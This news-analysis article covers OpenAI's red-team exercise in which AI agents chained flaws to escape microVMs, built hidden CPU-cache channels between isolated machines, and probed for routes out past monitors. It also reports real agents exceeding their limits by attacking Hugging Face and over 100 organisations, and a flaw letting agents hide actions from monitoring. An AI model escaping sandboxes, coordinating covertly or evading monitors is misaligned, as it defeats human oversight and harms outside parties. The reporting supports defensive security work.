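In the exercise, the agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents that OpenAI had isolated from them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that they worked in cooperating teams and ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber. OpenAI gave them the infrastructure's source code, configuration details, and documents on possible vulnerabilities. They attacked isolated copies that OpenAI had built for the exercise, so an escape would not have put them in the real research cluster.

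Some tests assumed that the inner layers had already failed. The agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host, and then tried to reach the internet. This shows whether the perimeter holds on its own, which a test that starts inside the container can't show if the agent never reaches the perimeter.

The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. UK AISI's container escape benchmark allowed at most 100 million tokens per attempt, so even 200 billion would be enough for 2,000 attempts of that size. More tokens generally led to more escapes in that benchmark, so a search on this scale is much better evidence than a handful of failed attempts.

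The agents found ways to escape virtual machines by combining several flaws, and to communicate secretly between separate virtual machines through shared hardware.

The escapes weaken the assumption that a microVM is a safe outer boundary for the strongest models. Ordinary virtual machines have also failed to contain a model. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits on an August experiment in which GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out often enough to remove the tester's doubts. Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many exploitable parts, and that even a seemingly harmless feature such as a display adds more. Firecracker and similar programs leave out most such features, but OpenAI's agents still found vulnerabilities in several microVM projects. Including fewer devices therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate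 it.

### Hidden communication

The agents sent secret messages because OpenAI had asked them to exchange made-up secrets, though some headlines suggest that they invented the method on their own initiative. In most of the tests, OpenAI also pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol. Most of the channels were slow and hard for models to use. The method is not new, since researchers demonstrated a similar link between two of Amazon's virtual machines in 2017. The exercise shows what agents can do on request, but provides little evidence of how often they would try it unasked.

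This kind of link needs two cooperating programs, unlike the side-channel attacks that Firecracker's designers wanted to limit, in which one program spies on another. It also can't send data to the internet by itself, because the receiver has to be on the same computer. But agents could use it to coordinate, or a hijacked agent could use it to pass secrets to an attacker's program. Network monitoring wouldn't detect this, because the link produces no network traffic.

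Even a slow channel could help agents coordinate. In July, messages between agents helped draw hundreds of them into the attack on Hugging Face. An operator could prevent most communication through shared processors by giving every run its own computer, but this would be very expensive, since one server can hold hundreds of microVMs. OpenAI has instead extended its monitoring to check for attempts to coordinate.

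### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI says it has disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual machine projects. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* lists contributions to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Moby (the open-source project behind Docker) and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. These fixes also benefit the many other operators who use the same software.

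The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression library from Google. If a program used Brotli to unpack malicious data, an attacker could run code on the system without having an account there. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, includes the library, as do Bun and Envoy. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but they had not released a new version, so users remained exposed for months. Brotli and Node.js released fixed versions on October 21.

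Diario TI, citing Interesting Engineering, adds that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the exercise went on. This may mean that OpenAI had removed most of the flaws, or only that these models had found most of what they could. OpenAI expects future models to discover vulnerabilities that are unknown today. It has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and now considers the results when deciding whether a training run may proceed.

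### What the agents did not find

OpenAI's main reassurance is that its agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that were difficult to use, or easy ones that would have triggered an alert. TechCentral.ie reports that the monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass security, but OpenAI's quoted statement does not support that claim.

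The distinction matters because in September the monitors detected the agent quickly, but nobody stopped it for hours. When a route is open but visible, safety depends on how reliably the stop works, so OpenAI reviewed its automatic stops as well as its monitors during the pause.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have confirmed the Brotli flaw better than any other part of OpenAI's account. Node.js rates it as high-severity and credits OpenAI's researchers with reporting it. On October 22, researchers at the security company Imperva reported that they had run their own code on an official Node.js image by sending it manipulated data.

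Public records also document some of the work on containers. Moby's developers changed the filter that restricts system calls. An advisory for Kata Containers describes a flaw that let a user in the container take control of the guest system. As far as its developers know, the flaw did not give control of the host or other containers. The advisory dates from February 2026, well before the September pause, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI repaired during the pause.

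These records show that developers repaired particular flaws, but they can't show that the whole environment is secure. OpenAI is the only source for the September detection time, the red-team results and the claim about hidden routes. Diario TI therefore treats the October post as the company's own technical account, not an independent audit.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research took a closer look at OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. The review was separate from the red-team exercise, so it does not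 disprove OpenAI's claim about hidden routes, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask for a test of the monitors as well as the isolation.

### The price of an offline environment

In August, OpenAI wrote that its stricter research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". At that time, it had yet to move a significant number of tasks to upgraded environments. According to Help Net Security, the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. The September pause followed a two-week pause in August.

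The loss of realism is harder to measure. A saved page does not change, and a copy of a website responds to a visitor only in the ways somebody has built in. OpenAI says that training and "most evaluation" do not need the live internet, which implies that some evaluation does. Tests of hacking ability are the most likely exception, since a real attacker would use the internet. OpenAI has not published a measurement of how much less its models learn from stored pages, and it has an interest in presenting the loss as small.

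Since July, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A closed environment protects such organisations, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's research, while OpenAI bears most of the expense.

A stricter design would physically separate the data centres from the internet, which is called air-gapping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would then have to work on site at data centres around the world. He doubted that the extra security would justify the expense, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. But security experts interviewed in July for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought that air-gapped tests might be essential for the models with the strongest hacking skills, because OpenAI's agents had already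 got past ordinary network restrictions.

Adler was talking about whole data centres and the experts about test environments, so their positions differ less than they seem to. A company could air-gap a small cluster for its most dangerous evaluations and leave the rest of its research connected. Those evaluations would then run without the outside connections for logging and authentication, which are the weak point in OpenAI's design. Agents could still communicate through shared hardware inside the cluster.

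### Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's post, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. TechCentral.ie describes the change as ending live web access for internal evaluations. If the change goes no further, Anthropic's restriction is narrower than OpenAI's, which covers frontier training and most evaluation.

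UK AISI's approach allows more live internet access than OpenAI's. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents in its own cyber ranges acted against real people, and it resumed most of its evaluations around October 1. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the promised changes to internet access, monitoring and test design are now in place. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI tests what an attacker could do with a model, so it would lose more by using a stored copy of the web than a company that mainly wants to teach a model to browse.

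OpenAI has set no date for restoring access. It will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained what would meet that standard.

### Does a sandbox suffice?

On September 30, the cryptographer Matthew Green asked this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He presents himself mostly as a referee of other people's arguments, and he starts with what went wrong. OpenAI's agents began probing for a way out around April, and when OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it left a weeks-old flaw in the Linux kernel unpatched. Outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites, and the September escape happened even though OpenAI had tightened its controls.

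Much of this record is compatible with the view that sandboxing works if people do it properly. Staff can install a kernel patch, correct a DNS setting and act on an alert. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that isolation is harder than the public imagines but still tractable.

Two other facts in Green's account are harder to fit into that view. The agents broke through the package service using flaws unknown to its maker, so patching could not have closed them in advance. OpenAI's alignment researchers have also shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although Green says nobody has yet seen one in the wild. Such an injection would be the kind of worm Green has warned about, and it could spread between agents through permitted channels even if every sandbox worked as designed.

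On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. OpenAI now combines sandboxing with monitoring, training for aligned behaviour and controls on the wider system. During training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on the sandbox and the monitors. After release, it relies more on the model's training and the product's controls, because an agent in Codex works on the user's own computer, often with real files and accounts.

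Monitoring works best when a model writes down what it intends to do. OpenAI acknowledges that a model which plans to cheat without mentioning it is harder to catch, so the company tests during training how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions.

Someone also has to judge whether the combination is strong enough for a particular run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI models are harder to assess with the same rigour, because each new level of ability brings unpredicted behaviour.
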